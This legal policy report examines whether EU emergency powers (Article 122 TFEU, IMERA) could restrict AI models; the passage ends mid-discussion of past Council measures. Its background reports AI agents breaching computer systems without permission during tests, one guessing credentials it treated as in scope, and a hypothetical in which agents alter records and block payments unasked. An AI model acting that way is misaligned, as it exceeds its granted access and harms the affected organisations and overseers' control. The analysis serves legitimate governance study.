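# Could EU emergency powers be used to restrict AI? Article 122 TFEU and the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

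## EU powers and the kinds of AI restriction in question

The European Union has two general legal instruments for crises: Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) and the newer *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), or IMERA. Article 122(1) allows the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, to adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" on a proposal from the European Commission and without the European Parliament. Parliament and the Council adopted IMERA after the COVID-19 pandemic to keep the internal market working in a crisis, so that goods, services, people and capital can still move freely between member states. IMERA has applied since 29 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has entered into force*. The question is whether either instrument could support a Union-wide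 restriction on the deployment of AI.

Whether the EU could use emergency powers to restrict AI became a practical question in 2026, when several AI companies reported that their own systems had entered computers without permission. These systems were agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. In an August technical report, OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported that month. In September, Google said that one of its Gemini models had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules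 Are Enough*). All three cases began in testing rather than in a product on sale, which matters for the law.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, counted the loss of human control over AI among the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). On 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted development of the most advanced models to slow and would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts to slow it, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). Companies can decline such an invitation, and the EU can order them to act only if the treaties give it the legal power to do so.

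### Where EU powers come from

Under the principle of conferral, in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act only where the member states have given it power in the treaties; all other powers stay with them. A national parliament, by contrast, can usually legislate on anything its constitution does not rule out. No treaty article deals with AI as such, and none lets an EU institution declare a general state of emergency. The European Parliament has proposed adding an emergency clause to the TFEU. For now, the treaties contain scattered, narrower provisions for sudden migration, economic difficulties, balance-of-payments trouble, disasters and armed attack. *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union*, a legal study, tries to interpret these as one system.

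Every binding EU act needs a legal basis, which is a treaty article that empowers the EU to adopt it and sets the procedure. Article 114 TFEU, the general power to harmonise national rules for the internal market, makes Parliament an equal partner of the Council, whereas Article 122 gives Parliament no part in adopting the act. If the institutions choose the wrong article, the Court of Justice can annul the act even if nobody objects to its content.

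The European Commission is the EU's executive. It drafts nearly all legislative proposals and enforces much of the resulting law. The Council represents the member states' governments, and Parliament represents the voters, who elect it directly. The Court of Justice interprets EU law and reviews whether the other institutions have complied with it. The European Council is separate from the Council. It consists of heads of state or government and sets the EU's political direction, but it passes no laws. Most EU law is made through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Commission proposes a text and both Parliament and the Council must agree to it. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, took about three years to pass under this procedure.

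These procedures produce different classes of act, and an act's class determines what a court can review it against. The institutions adopt legislative acts, such as the AI Act and IMERA, by a legislative procedure. IMERA's preamble lists Articles 21, 46 and 114 TFEU as its legal basis. A non-legislative act can also be based directly on a treaty article, and Council measures under Article 122 are an example. An implementing act applies an existing law and depends on that law for its validity. The Council adopts one to activate IMERA's emergency mode.

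*Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (Mańko, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, explains that Article 122 measures are non-legislative but rank equally with legislative acts, so a court cannot strike them down for failing to conform to one. A Council regulation under Article 122 would therefore not be void merely because it went further than the AI Act. Under IMERA, by contrast, the Council and the Commission can use implementing acts only to order what the regulation provides for. The legal question for Article 122 is thus how broadly a few words of the treaty can be read, while for IMERA it is what a long and detailed regulation contains.

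The freedom Article 122 gives the Council weakens the legitimacy of the measures it adopts. Mańko records praise for the article's speed, but also complaints that it bypasses the European Parliament, the EU's only directly elected institution. In 2020, Parliament called for limits on its use.

The EU is also supposed to use its tools in a rough order. *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* distinguishes between risk regulation, which works day to day to make disasters less likely; crisis management, which deals with large risks that have come true; and emergency powers, which are a last resort when the existing crisis framework proves insufficient. Under this scheme, the AI Act is risk regulation, IMERA is crisis management and Article 122 is an emergency power. The case for asking the Council to use Article 122 is therefore weaker the more the AI Act can do about a dangerous model.

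### What an order could restrict

In the rest of this report, "AI restriction" means a binding order that limits, suspends or ends the supply or use of an AI model or system in the EU. These orders differ in whom they bind and how much supply or use they still allow, and a legal basis that supports one may not support another.

The quickest restriction is to suspend a hosted service. Many of the strongest models run on the provider's own servers, and customers reach them through a website or an API (a channel through which one program calls another), so the provider can turn them off centrally. This happened recently in the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that at 5:21 pm on 12 June it had received an export control directive covering access by any foreign national to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It disabled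 both for all customers, Americans included, and left its other models running. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and pointed out that companies also reach such models indirectly, through internal tools and agents that pass requests on. Access was back by 1 July, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026). An EU order would presumably apply by place and not by nationality, which is easier to administer, but the US case shows that a suspension can affect many more people than the order covers.

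Withdrawing a model from the market goes further, because the provider may no longer offer it in the EU in any form. This works well for a hosted model but badly for an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. Withdrawal stops the official supply but does not affect copies already downloaded, and an order to stop using those would have to bind a great many users individually. If open models are closing the gap with the leading ones, as the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states, this limitation will matter more over time. Under the AI Act, the Commission already has powers to restrict, withdraw and recall general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many systems.

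A ban on particular uses binds the organisations that deploy the model. For example, hospitals might have to disconnect agents from patient records while other users could keep theirs running. This is the mildest of these orders if the authorities know which use is causing the harm, but it is nearly useless otherwise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares interviewed, suggested a variant that binds the provider instead, by restricting a model's internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problem.

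Limits on computing power apply further up the supply chain, to the data centres and cloud companies that run the chips. A cap could slow a provider's service or its development of new models, but the same chips may also run software unrelated to the danger. An order to stop training applies to the developer before any product exists. It is a borderline case under the definition above, because nobody yet supplies or uses the model. An EU order would also reach few developers, since frontier capabilities are mainly developed outside the EU, according to the European Commission.

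Yet the incidents of 2026 happened at this stage, and lawyers disagree about whether existing EU law covers it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that applying it to unreleased models raises hard questions of interpretation. The Commission says providers' duties begin when a model's large pre-training run starts. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier has added that the Act is enforceable from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. But a duty to assess risks during training does not by itself give anyone the power to stop the training.

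### Proposals so far

No EU institution, academic or think tank appears to have proposed using Article 122 or IMERA to restrict AI, although a proposal in a little-read working paper could easily have been missed. The absence is a little surprising for Article 122. *EU Emergency*, a law journal article on Article 122, observes that the provision has become central to the EU's response to crises since 2008.

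The Commission's position probably explains much of it. Regnier calls the current rules "fully fit for purpose", and the Commission also said, when asked about slowing AI development, that the EU has "everything in place". The Council can act under Article 122 only on a Commission proposal, and a Commission that holds this view has little reason to draft one.

Its critics in Parliament have asked for other measures. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, wants more staff and political backing for the AI Office, the Commission department of around 125 people that supervises general-purpose models. He and three colleagues also complain of "legislative gaps" after the EU shelved its plans for AI liability rules, The New Indian Express reports. The full Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that calls for, among other things, an international agreement modelled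 on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times (*MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). National leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin and will return to it on 5 February 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*).

The EU's most concrete preparation for an AI crisis is in the July action plan. The European Commission intends to publish a blueprint by the end of 2026 on how European organisations get access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. It should include contingency measures in case a provider or a non-EU government restricts or withdraws that access. The blueprint is guidance and will place no new obligations on providers. For dangerous models, the plan relies on the AI Act and a new European capacity for evaluating models, which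 is due in 2027 and is meant to produce early warnings. The plan's opening list of the EU's legal foundations for cybersecurity in the age of AI contains five laws and includes neither Article 122 nor IMERA.

Outside the EU institutions, the main complaint is that nobody has settled in advance what would count as a crisis or who would act. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes exercises in which participants spent their time debating what they were facing, and afterwards asked for escalation thresholds to be agreed beforehand. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) finds that response capacity "exists on paper only". Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) predicts little international coordination before a crisis and urges states and companies to prepare for one. A government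 could follow this advice on readiness without choosing a legal basis. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 explicitly lists AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), whereas the only sector Article 122(1) mentions is energy.

### Three test cases

With no draft measure to examine, the legal notions need invented facts to work on. The following three situations are hypothetical.

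**The damage case.** A company outside the EU sells access to a widely used general-purpose model. Hospitals use agents that run on it to schedule operations and order medicines, and payment firms use them to check suspicious transactions. Over two days the agents begin to alter records and block transfers without being asked to. Hospitals in six member states postpone operations, and card payments fail in the same countries. The provider cannot explain the fault, and its first repair does not last. The Commission wants the hosted service suspended across the EU or, failing that, the agents disconnected from hospitals and payment systems until someone finds the cause. A full suspension would also cut off thousands of customers whose agents work normally.

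In the **warning case**, a provider releases a new model throughout the EU as a hosted service. Shortly afterwards, independent evaluators report that it could guide a moderately skilled attacker through most steps of an attack on a power grid. The provider disputes the finding. No grid has failed, and prices and supplies are unaffected. The Commission wants the model suspended until the provider can show that its safeguards hold. The American directive of June 2026 was similar. By Anthropic's account, the government was acting on a suspected method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and the company thought the evidence showed only minor, already known weaknesses.

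**The dependence case.** A provider withdraws a model from all its European customers at a day's notice, either by choice or on its government's orders. Tax offices, software firms and hospitals rely on the model for their daily work. They could switch to rival models, but this would take weeks, and the rivals lack the server capacity to take everyone at once. For Europe, the June directive was a small version of this. It took months for the EU to test Mythos after the US orders, and an unnamed EU official conceded to The New Indian Express that the problem could recur. The EU would first want to secure supply, perhaps by ordering the provider to keep the service running for a time. It would restrict AI use only indirectly, if there were too little remaining capacity and reserving it for hospitals meant refusing it to other users.

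## What counts as an emergency under Article 122

The word "emergency" does not appear in Article 122, although lawyers usually call it an emergency clause. Whether the Council could use it in the damage, warning or dependence case depends on the meaning of some rather vague phrases. Paragraph 1 lets the Council decide, "in a spirit of solidarity between Member States", on "measures appropriate to the economic situation". It gives the example of a situation where "severe difficulties arise in the supply of certain products", and singles out energy.

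The Council can act under Article 122 without anyone first declaring an emergency. It explains in the measure's preamble why the situation calls for it, and the Court of Justice can check that reasoning afterwards. *Health Emergency Response at EU Level* (Kurcz, 2025) identifies one exception, a 2022 regulation on medical supplies. The Council can activate the powers in that regulation only after the EU has formally recognised a public health emergency.

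### The wording of paragraph 1

Read literally, "economic situation" would cover any state of the economy, good or bad. Merijn Chamon, in a 2023 study for the European Parliament quoted by Mańko, stresses that the wording is open-ended and does not confine the Council to crises. The Council's lawyers read it more narrowly in a 2020 opinion on the EU's pandemic recovery fund. They argued that the two paragraphs of Article 122 belong together and that the emergency rationale of the second also applies to the first. Ulrich Häde, in a German commentary on the treaties, holds that the economic situation must be problematic or at risk of becoming so.

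Storr and Wallner (2023), in *EU emergency measures in energy law*, derive four conditions, some of which are not written in the article itself. The economic difficulties must be serious, the measures must be appropriate to them, the source of the difficulties must be causally linked to the aims of the measure, and the matter must be too urgent to wait for the ordinary legislative procedure. Storr and Wallner require serious difficulties because member states remain responsible for economic policy, so the EU should step in only exceptionally. The European Parliament relies on a similar list in its pending court case against SAFE, the EU's loan scheme for defence purchases. According to Finabel (2026), a body that works on cooperation between European armies, Parliament disputes that SAFE meets the conditions of exceptionality, urgency, economic adversity and subsidiarity (the rule that the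 EU acts only where member states cannot achieve enough alone).

A cautious Council would assume that the stricter readings are right. Even Chamon's reading would be of limited help in restricting AI, because it removes the need for a crisis but still requires an economic situation that calls for a response.

The supply example begins with "in particular", so other kinds of economic trouble can qualify too. Mańko reports that the Council's lawyers accept this, but infer from the example that a different kind of crisis would have to be roughly as serious as a severe shortage.

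A hosted AI model is, in everyday terms, a service rather than one of the "products" Article 122 mentions. This matters little because the article's example is not exhaustive, and the servers and chips that run the model are products anyway. The article also mentions energy but is not limited to it. Most measures under it do concern energy, as Kurcz notes, but the Council has also used it or its predecessors for farming, fisheries, humanitarian support during the migration crisis, medical supplies and defence.

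*EU Emergency*, whose lead author was director-general of the Commission's legal service, treats the reference to solidarity as binding. On this reading, the institutions must weigh the interests of the member states, the EU as a whole and other stakeholders. Some scholars went further and argued that the EU could not use paragraph 1 to interfere with a state's economic policy against its will. Storr and Wallner reject this because the Council votes by qualified majority and has adopted measures despite opposition. Poland and Hungary voted against the gas-saving regulation of August 2022, and Slovakia and Poland voted against the regulation on energy prices two months later. If the Council wanted to suspend an AI model, it would have to consider the interests of a member state whose hospitals and firms use the model without trouble, but it would not need that state's consent.

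The same phrase ties the clause to events within the EU. Christoph Turecek argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Courageous or Naïve about the Reparations Loan for Ukraine?* (2026) that the economic situation must be inside the Union, since the solidarity in question is between member states. This argument would not help a provider based in California or China if the damage occurred in Europe.

### Paragraph 2 and financial assistance

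Paragraph 2 is much more like a disaster clause. It applies when a member state "is in difficulties or is seriously threatened with severe difficulties" because of a natural disaster or an exceptional occurrence beyond its control. An AI failure that spread through hospitals and payment systems could plausibly qualify. But paragraph 2 only allows the Council to grant the state EU financial assistance. The Council first did so in 2010, with a fund that lent to Ireland and Portugal during the debt crisis. After an AI incident, it could use paragraph 2 to help a government pay for repairs, but not to order anyone to switch a model off.

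Paragraph 1 is a general rule, and paragraph 2 is a special rule for financial assistance, so most lawyers conclude that paragraph 1 cannot be used to provide such assistance. The Council has nevertheless cited both together, for example in 2020 for SURE, a scheme that helped member states limit unemployment during the pandemic. Only paragraph 1 could support an AI restriction, and its trigger does not mention disasters or exceptional occurrences.

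### How the clause developed

The clause goes back to the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community (EEC) in 1957. It was part of an article on conjunctural policy, an old term for managing short-term ups and downs in the economy.

| Treaty | Provision | Situation covered | Council vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 1957 | Article 103 EEC | Measures "appropriate to the situation"; also difficulties in the supply of certain products | Unanimity, with a qualified majority for directives on the details |
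| Maastricht, 1992 | Article 103a(1) | The "economic situation", with severe supply difficulties as an example | Unanimity |
| Amsterdam, 1997 | Article 100(1) | Unchanged | Unanimity |
| Nice, 2001 | Article 100(1) | Unchanged | Qualified majority |
| Lisbon, 2007 | Article 122(1) TFEU | Adds solidarity between member states and the mention of energy | Qualified majority |

The Maastricht Treaty added the word "economic" and the separate paragraph on financial assistance. The earlier text referred only to "the situation", which might have made it slightly easier to include a danger that is not itself economic, although its place in an article on economic policy weighed against that reading.

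The Treaty of Nice changed the Council's voting rule from unanimity to qualified majority. Mańko's briefing describes the reverse, but the Maastricht text it quotes already has the Council "acting unanimously", and Storr and Wallner also place the unanimity rule before Nice. The move to qualified majority made the conditions for using the clause more important. Any government could previously veto a use it thought improper, but an outvoted government now has to persuade the Court that the facts did not meet the conditions.

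The oldest precedents are also a weaker guide than their number suggests. By 2010 the Council had adopted 137 acts under the EEC version of the article, which required unanimity for the main decision, and only a handful under later versions. The large, contested measures began with the pandemic.

### What the Court of Justice has said

The leading judgments concern exchange rates, bail-outs and government debt. They show what the judges look for, but none of them settles how the Court would treat a faulty AI model.

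In *Balkan-Import-Export* (case 5/73, 1973), a German importer objected to border charges on agricultural goods. The Council had introduced them in 1971 under Article 103 EEC, after floating exchange rates upset the common farm prices. The Court had to decide whether the Council should have used the treaty's agricultural powers instead. It accepted Article 103 as an interim solution because the Council could not act quickly enough under the agricultural provisions, but it expected the Council to move to the proper legal basis later. *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* concludes from the judgment that the clause requires urgency and the lack of any other legal basis on which the Council could act in time. An AI incident would easily meet the urgency test if the alternative were a new law, but much less easily if the Commission already had power to suspend the model.

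A year earlier, the Court had found that Article 103 gave the Council wide discretion, to be exercised in the common interest. Judges who start from that position are unlikely to redo the Council's economic forecast, but they would want to see that the Council had made one.

In *Pringle* (C-370/12, 2012), Thomas Pringle, a member of the Irish parliament, challenged the European Stability Mechanism, a permanent rescue fund that the euro states had set up by a separate treaty during the euro crisis. The Court held that the fund did not encroach on the EU's own powers, including those under Article 122. Paragraph 1 was not a suitable basis for financial assistance to states in trouble, and paragraph 2 allowed only ad hoc assistance, so neither could have supported a permanent fund.

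The Court was similarly strict in *Anagnostakis* (C-589/15 P, 2017). Alexios Anagnostakis had proposed a European citizens' initiative, a petition that asks the Commission to propose a law, to allow a heavily indebted state to refuse repayment on grounds of necessity. The Commission declined to register it, and the Court upheld that decision because Article 122(1) offered no basis for such a rule. The two judgments show that even an economic crisis as severe as Europe's debt crisis does not make every proposed remedy lawful under paragraph 1.

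The newest guidance is an opinion by Athanasios Rantos, an Advocate General, who independently proposes a solution to the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Courts in Belgium and Ireland had asked whether Article 122(1) was a valid basis for the EU's 2022 levy on the surplus profits of energy companies. On 22 October 2026 he concluded that it was. He considered the levy an urgent, temporary and proportionate economic measure to soften the effects of the energy crisis on businesses and consumers, according to the Court's press release, *Advocate General Rantos* (2026). The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they follow it, their ruling will support the argument that the origin of a crisis is irrelevant, since a war caused this one and he based his reasoning on its effects in the European economy. The ruling will be less useful for a crisis that has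 not started, because energy prices had already risen when the Council acted.

### Is AI harm an economic situation?

The argument for using Article 122 after an AI incident starts from the open wording of paragraph 1. Supply difficulties are only an example, so other kinds of economic crisis can qualify. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine were not economic events in themselves, but the Council used Article 122 because of their economic effects. An AI incident that does comparable economic damage should therefore qualify, whatever its technical cause.

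Hardly anyone disputes that the list is open. An opponent could still say that the general phrase should be read in light of the example, and that a few days of malfunctioning software are far less serious than the loss of a country's gas supply. This is a fair objection to small incidents, but it applies to small incidents of every kind and gives no reason to treat AI differently. The Council would, however, need figures to show how severe the incident was. Even a real energy crisis may not be severe enough to justify repeating the EU's 2022 measures. Benjamin Angel, the Commission's director of direct taxation, said in April 2026 that a similar windfall tax would be difficult to introduce in response to the conflict in the Middle East, partly because prices were much lower than in 2022, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Middle East Conflict Complicates EU Energy Windfall Tax Push* (2026). He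 was talking about tax policy, not the limits of Article 122, but a Council that acted on AI would face the same comparison with 2022.

The pandemic and war precedents are the best evidence that a non-economic cause is acceptable. The preamble to the 2022 regulation on medical supplies presents it as an economic policy measure, meant to protect the EU from the negative growth, unemployment and market disruption that a health crisis can cause. Kurcz still thinks that supplying medicines and vaccines is mainly a health measure. If he is right, the Council has already used paragraph 1 for a measure whose main purpose was not economic, and no court has annulled it.

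But the Council's practice is not law. *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* relies heavily on institutional practice but acknowledges that it may not be decisive. Päivi Leino-Sandberg and Matthias Ruffert, two of the scholars Mańko cites, think the EU stretched Article 122 too far when it created the recovery fund. Rantos's opinion only partly answers the critics, because a levy on energy companies during an energy crisis is close to the treaty's own example, and a court could accept that levy but still reject a suspension of AI.

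A more fundamental objection is that a hazard is not an economic situation. Kurcz, who works at HERA, the Commission's department for health emergencies, but writes in a personal capacity, finds that the Council's power to activate the medical measures depends on how grave the economic situation is, not on how grave the health situation is. The Council would have to demonstrate an economic situation that needs addressing. Early in an outbreak, when quick action does the most good, it would have only economic predictions to go on, if any. The same reasoning would exclude an AI model that puts lives at risk but leaves the economy undisturbed. Other parts of the treaties support his reading, since they deal with disasters in Article 122(2) and in Article 222, the solidarity clause, which also covers terrorist attacks and which no member state has ever invoked.

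Defenders of a broad reading can reply that the hazard only has to cause the economic situation, not be one itself. This is a good answer for an incident with heavy damage, and it matches what the Council did in the pandemic. But almost every large hazard has economic consequences. If any consequence were enough, the Council could use paragraph 1 against floods, organised crime or disinformation, and the principle of conferral would do little to limit it in a crisis. Storr and Wallner cite the legal scholar Martin Nettesheim's view that the provision must not develop into a general clause, which their causal condition is meant to prevent.

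The Commission has been willing to defend a long causal chain to justify using Article 122, as with the recent plan for a reparations loan to Ukraine. It first proposed to base the loan on Article 122(1), arguing that Europe's defence and security architecture, of which it considered Ukraine an integral part, was intrinsically connected to the EU's economic situation. Turecek, writing on Völkerrechtsblog, called the proposal entirely out of scope, and the EU eventually agreed the loan on more conventional legal bases. No court ruled on the proposal. A proposal to suspend an AI model because its misuse might one day weaken the economy would face the same criticism.

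In other AI incidents, the causal chain would be short. If agents blocked bank transfers, businesses would go unpaid, and disconnecting the agents would remove the cause. The chain would be much longer if a frightening demonstration made people avoid online services and sales fell over the following months. The argument from the pandemic and the war works for the first kind of incident but is doubtful for the second, even if the eventual losses were the same.

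### Acting before the harm

The Council adopted its gas-saving regulation of 5 August 2022 partly because of harm that had not yet happened. It cited the "significant risk" that Russia would halt its gas deliveries completely, abruptly and unilaterally, and concluded that member states should cut demand before the winter. As Storr and Wallner set out, the preamble also described harm that was already under way. Russia had reduced supplies, and prices were historically high and volatile, which added to inflation. Because the Council did not rely on the risk of a complete halt alone, it is uncertain whether that risk would have been enough to justify the regulation.

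The Council also matched its demands to what it knew. It began with voluntary savings, which would become compulsory only if it later made a separate decision to declare an alert. The regulation is therefore a better precedent for preparing an intervention than for imposing the most drastic one based on a forecast.

Oil stocks are an older and in some ways clearer example. In the 1960s the Council used the supply provision of the EEC Treaty to make member states hold minimum oil reserves, so the treaty already allowed precautions against shortages that had not yet happened. But a duty to store oil is a mild burden compared with an order to withdraw a newly launched product, and a court would probably expect better evidence for such an order.

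The text of Article 122 can be read either way on whether a threatened crisis is enough under paragraph 1. Paragraph 2 expressly covers a state that is "seriously threatened" with difficulties, whereas the example in paragraph 1 requires that difficulties "arise". A provider's lawyers would surely argue that the drafters included threats in paragraph 2 and could have done the same in paragraph 1. The Council could answer that the wording about difficulties belongs only to the example, and that an economy facing an imminent crisis is already in a bad economic situation. The literature mostly supports the Council's reading. Storr and Wallner accept "imminent economic problems" as sufficient, and Häde describes the provision as an instrument for preventing crises as well as softening them.

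A dangerous AI capability differs from the gas crisis in how imminent the harm is. In 2022, the supplier that might stop deliveries had already begun to reduce them. With an AI model, someone has to want to misuse it, get past the safeguards and carry out an attack large enough to affect the economy. Evaluators can test what the model can do, but they are poorly placed to judge whether anyone is about to misuse it.

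Evidence that meets such a standard could arrive too late. A gas shortage builds up over weeks, while a successful attack on a power grid could take effect within hours and leave the Council with nothing to prevent. This is a strong practical argument for emergency powers over AI, but a weaker argument about what Article 122 means, because an outbreak of disease poses the same timing problem and Kurcz still concludes that the Council must show an economic situation.

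### The trigger in the three cases

The damage case would probably meet the conditions of paragraph 1 if the failures continued, mainly because failed card payments are an economic problem on any reading. Postponed operations are a health problem, and their economic cost after two days would be small, so the Council would have to base its preamble on the payments, even if the hospitals dominated the news. If the agents had disrupted only hospitals, paragraph 1 would fit badly, although more people might die. Causation would be easy to show because the agents themselves block the transfers. Severity would be harder to show because two days of disruption in six member states is serious but short. The Council would need to argue that the disruption will continue, since the provider cannot explain the fault and its first repair did not last. After a week or two, few would dispute that the disruption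 was severe enough.

The warning case probably fails, because a disputed finding about what a model can do is not yet an economic difficulty. The Council's best argument is that the feared event is a loss of electricity, which is the kind of supply difficulty the treaty mentions. This answers the objection that a hazard is not an economic situation, since a long blackout would be one, but it does not show that a blackout is imminent. The assessment would change if intelligence services reported that a group was using the model against grid operators, or if operators began to shut down equipment as a precaution and electricity prices rose. Without such evidence, an immediate suspension would be easy to challenge, though the Council might defend a regulation that prepares for a suspension that takes effect only after a later alert, as with the compulsory gas savings.

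The dependence case is the closest of the three to the treaty's wording. The provider's withdrawal resembles Russia's cut in gas deliveries, and whether the company or its government made the decision doesn't affect the trigger. Severity is again the hard question, because customers can switch to rival models within weeks, some work can continue by hand in the meantime, and a late tax assessment does less harm than an unheated factory. If the shortage of server capacity held up payments, wages or hospital supplies across several countries, the Council could reasonably call the difficulties severe.

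## What an Article 122 measure can order companies to do

Article 122(1) doesn't list permitted measures, so the best guide to what the Council could order an AI company to do is what it has already ordered other companies to do. It has required little of most companies. The table sorts the main measures since 2020 by how heavily they burden private firms, from lightest to heaviest.

| Kind of measure | Examples | Who has to act |
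|---|---|---|
| Money | SURE loans against unemployment; SAFE loans for defence purchases | Governments that borrow |
| Coordination | Gas savings (2022/1369); faster renewable energy permits (2022/2577) | Member states and their authorities |
| Information and participation | Joint gas purchasing (2022/2576); medical supplies (2022/2372) | Gas companies; makers of medical products |
| Levies and revenue caps | Electricity revenue cap and fossil-fuel levy (2022/1854) | Energy companies |
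| Price limits | Gas price limit (2022/2578) | Exchanges and traders |
| Prohibition | Ban on transfers of Russian central bank assets (2025/2600) | Anyone who holds the assets |

### Measures that bind governments

Loans are of little use for restricting AI, because they place no duties on the company that provides the model.

The gas-saving rules also bound governments, although they affected companies too. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/1369* (2022) required every member state to use its best efforts to cut its gas consumption between August 2022 and March 2023 by at least 15% from its average for the same months of the previous five years. The cut would become compulsory if the Council declared a "Union alert". The Commission had to propose an alert if it saw a substantial risk of a severe shortage that voluntary savings could not address, or if the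 authorities of five member states with national alerts in force asked for one. Some states were exempt, such as those without a direct gas connection to another member state. If a government seemed likely to miss a compulsory target, the Commission could demand a plan and comment on it, but the regulation did not empower the Commission to impose fines.

Each government chose how to reduce gas use. It could pay companies to use less, limit heating and cooling, or encourage industry to switch fuels, so a factory had to cut its consumption only if national measures required it. *Coordinated demand-reduction measures for gas*, a summary on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, puts the total saving at 18% between August 2022 and December 2023, or about 101 billion cubic metres. The regulation lapsed at the end of March 2024, and the Council replaced it with a non-binding recommendation.

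A percentage target would do little in the damage case, because if agents are corrupting hospital records, using them 15% less leaves most of the problem in place. It would be more useful in the dependence case, where the problem is a shortage of server capacity. The gas regulation listed criteria for deciding which industrial customers to spare, including the effect on supply chains that are critical for society, lasting damage to installations and the scope for substitution. With few changes, the same criteria could be used to give hospitals access to a rival model before advertising agencies get it.

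Regulation 2022/2577 also addressed public authorities, requiring them to decide faster on permits for renewable energy projects. This eased a burden on companies, so it is not a model for restricting them.

### Duties to report and take part

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation enhancing solidarity through better coordination of gas purchases* (2022) intervened more directly in companies' business decisions. A company that planned to buy more than 5 terawatt-hours of gas a year from outside the EU had to notify the Commission, normally six weeks before signing the contract, according to the text reproduced by Lexaris, a legal database. The Commission could respond only with a recommendation. Member states also had to make gas companies pool part of their demand, equal to at least 15% of the volume needed to meet the EU's storage targets, so that a contractor could seek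 joint offers from suppliers. The companies could still decide not to buy after pooling their demand.

A stricter provision applied to pipelines. If a company used or offered for resale less than 80% of the capacity it had booked at a border point, averaged over a month, the pipeline operator generally had to offer the unused part to others. The company lost that capacity once another company bought it. Of the energy measures, this came closest to taking a resource from one firm and giving it to another. In the dependence case, the Council could adapt it to AI by ordering cloud companies to release server capacity that customers had reserved and left idle.

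The medical supplies regulation of October 2022 is a standing framework that imposes almost nothing until the Council adopts a second regulation to activate it. The second regulation selects which measures apply, for up to six months at a time. According to the text on Lexaris, the Commission can then ask producers to report their capacity and stocks within five days, including at plants outside the EU that they operate or buy from.

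Its powers over production are much weaker. The Commission can reorganise supply chains and production lines only in agreement with the member states concerned and after consulting the companies, and most of the listed steps begin with the word "facilitating". It can require a company to license its know-how only if the Commission funded the product's development or production and the company then gives up or fails to deliver. The regulation has no article on penalties.

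None of these measures is a good precedent for the obvious remedy in the dependence case, which is to order the provider to keep serving European customers. The Council has made companies report, pool their demand and give up capacity they weren't using. Even in its plans for another pandemic, it did not give itself or the Commission a general power to make an unwilling company supply its product. Past practice gives more support for rationing the remaining capacity than for forcing the provider to stay.

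### Levies and price limits

The energy price regulation of 6 October 2022 made energy companies give up some of their revenue or profits. According to its text on EUR-Lex, producers of electricity from wind, solar, nuclear power, lignite and several other sources could generally keep no more than €180 in revenue per megawatt-hour from December 2022 to June 2023. Oil, gas, coal and refinery companies had to pay a "solidarity contribution" of at least 33% on excess profits for 2022, 2023 or both years. It applied to the part of a company's profits that was more than 20% above its average for the four financial years from 2018. A company that had averaged €100 million a year and then made €200 million would pay it on €80 million.

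Both measures were costly but let companies keep producing and selling. They also relied on national authorities, which took time to get ready. A Council regulation applies directly in every member state, without the need for a national law. Ireland nevertheless prepared a bill to put the levy and the revenue cap into effect, and chose its energy regulator to administer the cap. The government published the outline of the bill on 21 March 2023, according to Oireachtas (2023), a record of the Irish parliament. By then the cap had applied for almost four months. A similar delay would matter more for an order to suspend a malfunctioning AI model, because a suspension can't be applied retroactively, whereas money can be collected late.

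The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/2578* (2022) went further by barring certain trades in contracts for future gas deliveries at TTF, a Dutch trading hub whose prices influence gas contracts across Europe. A price limit would take effect if the price for delivery in the following month exceeded €180 per megawatt-hour for three working days and was also €35 above a reference price based on other gas markets. From the day after an EU energy agency announced that these conditions were met, traders would not be allowed to submit orders priced more than €35 above the reference price, and exchanges would not be allowed to accept them. The limit would stay in force for at least 20 working days. The Council first adopted the regulation for one year from February 2023 and later extended it to the end of January 2025.

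An exchange that obeyed this rule would have to turn away willing customers, much as an AI provider would under a suspension order. The Council can also address companies by name. In the same regulation, it ordered two price-reporting firms, Platts Benchmark and Argus Benchmark Administration, to send their gas price assessments to the agency by 9 p.m. every day. An AI regulation that named a single provider or model would therefore have some precedent.

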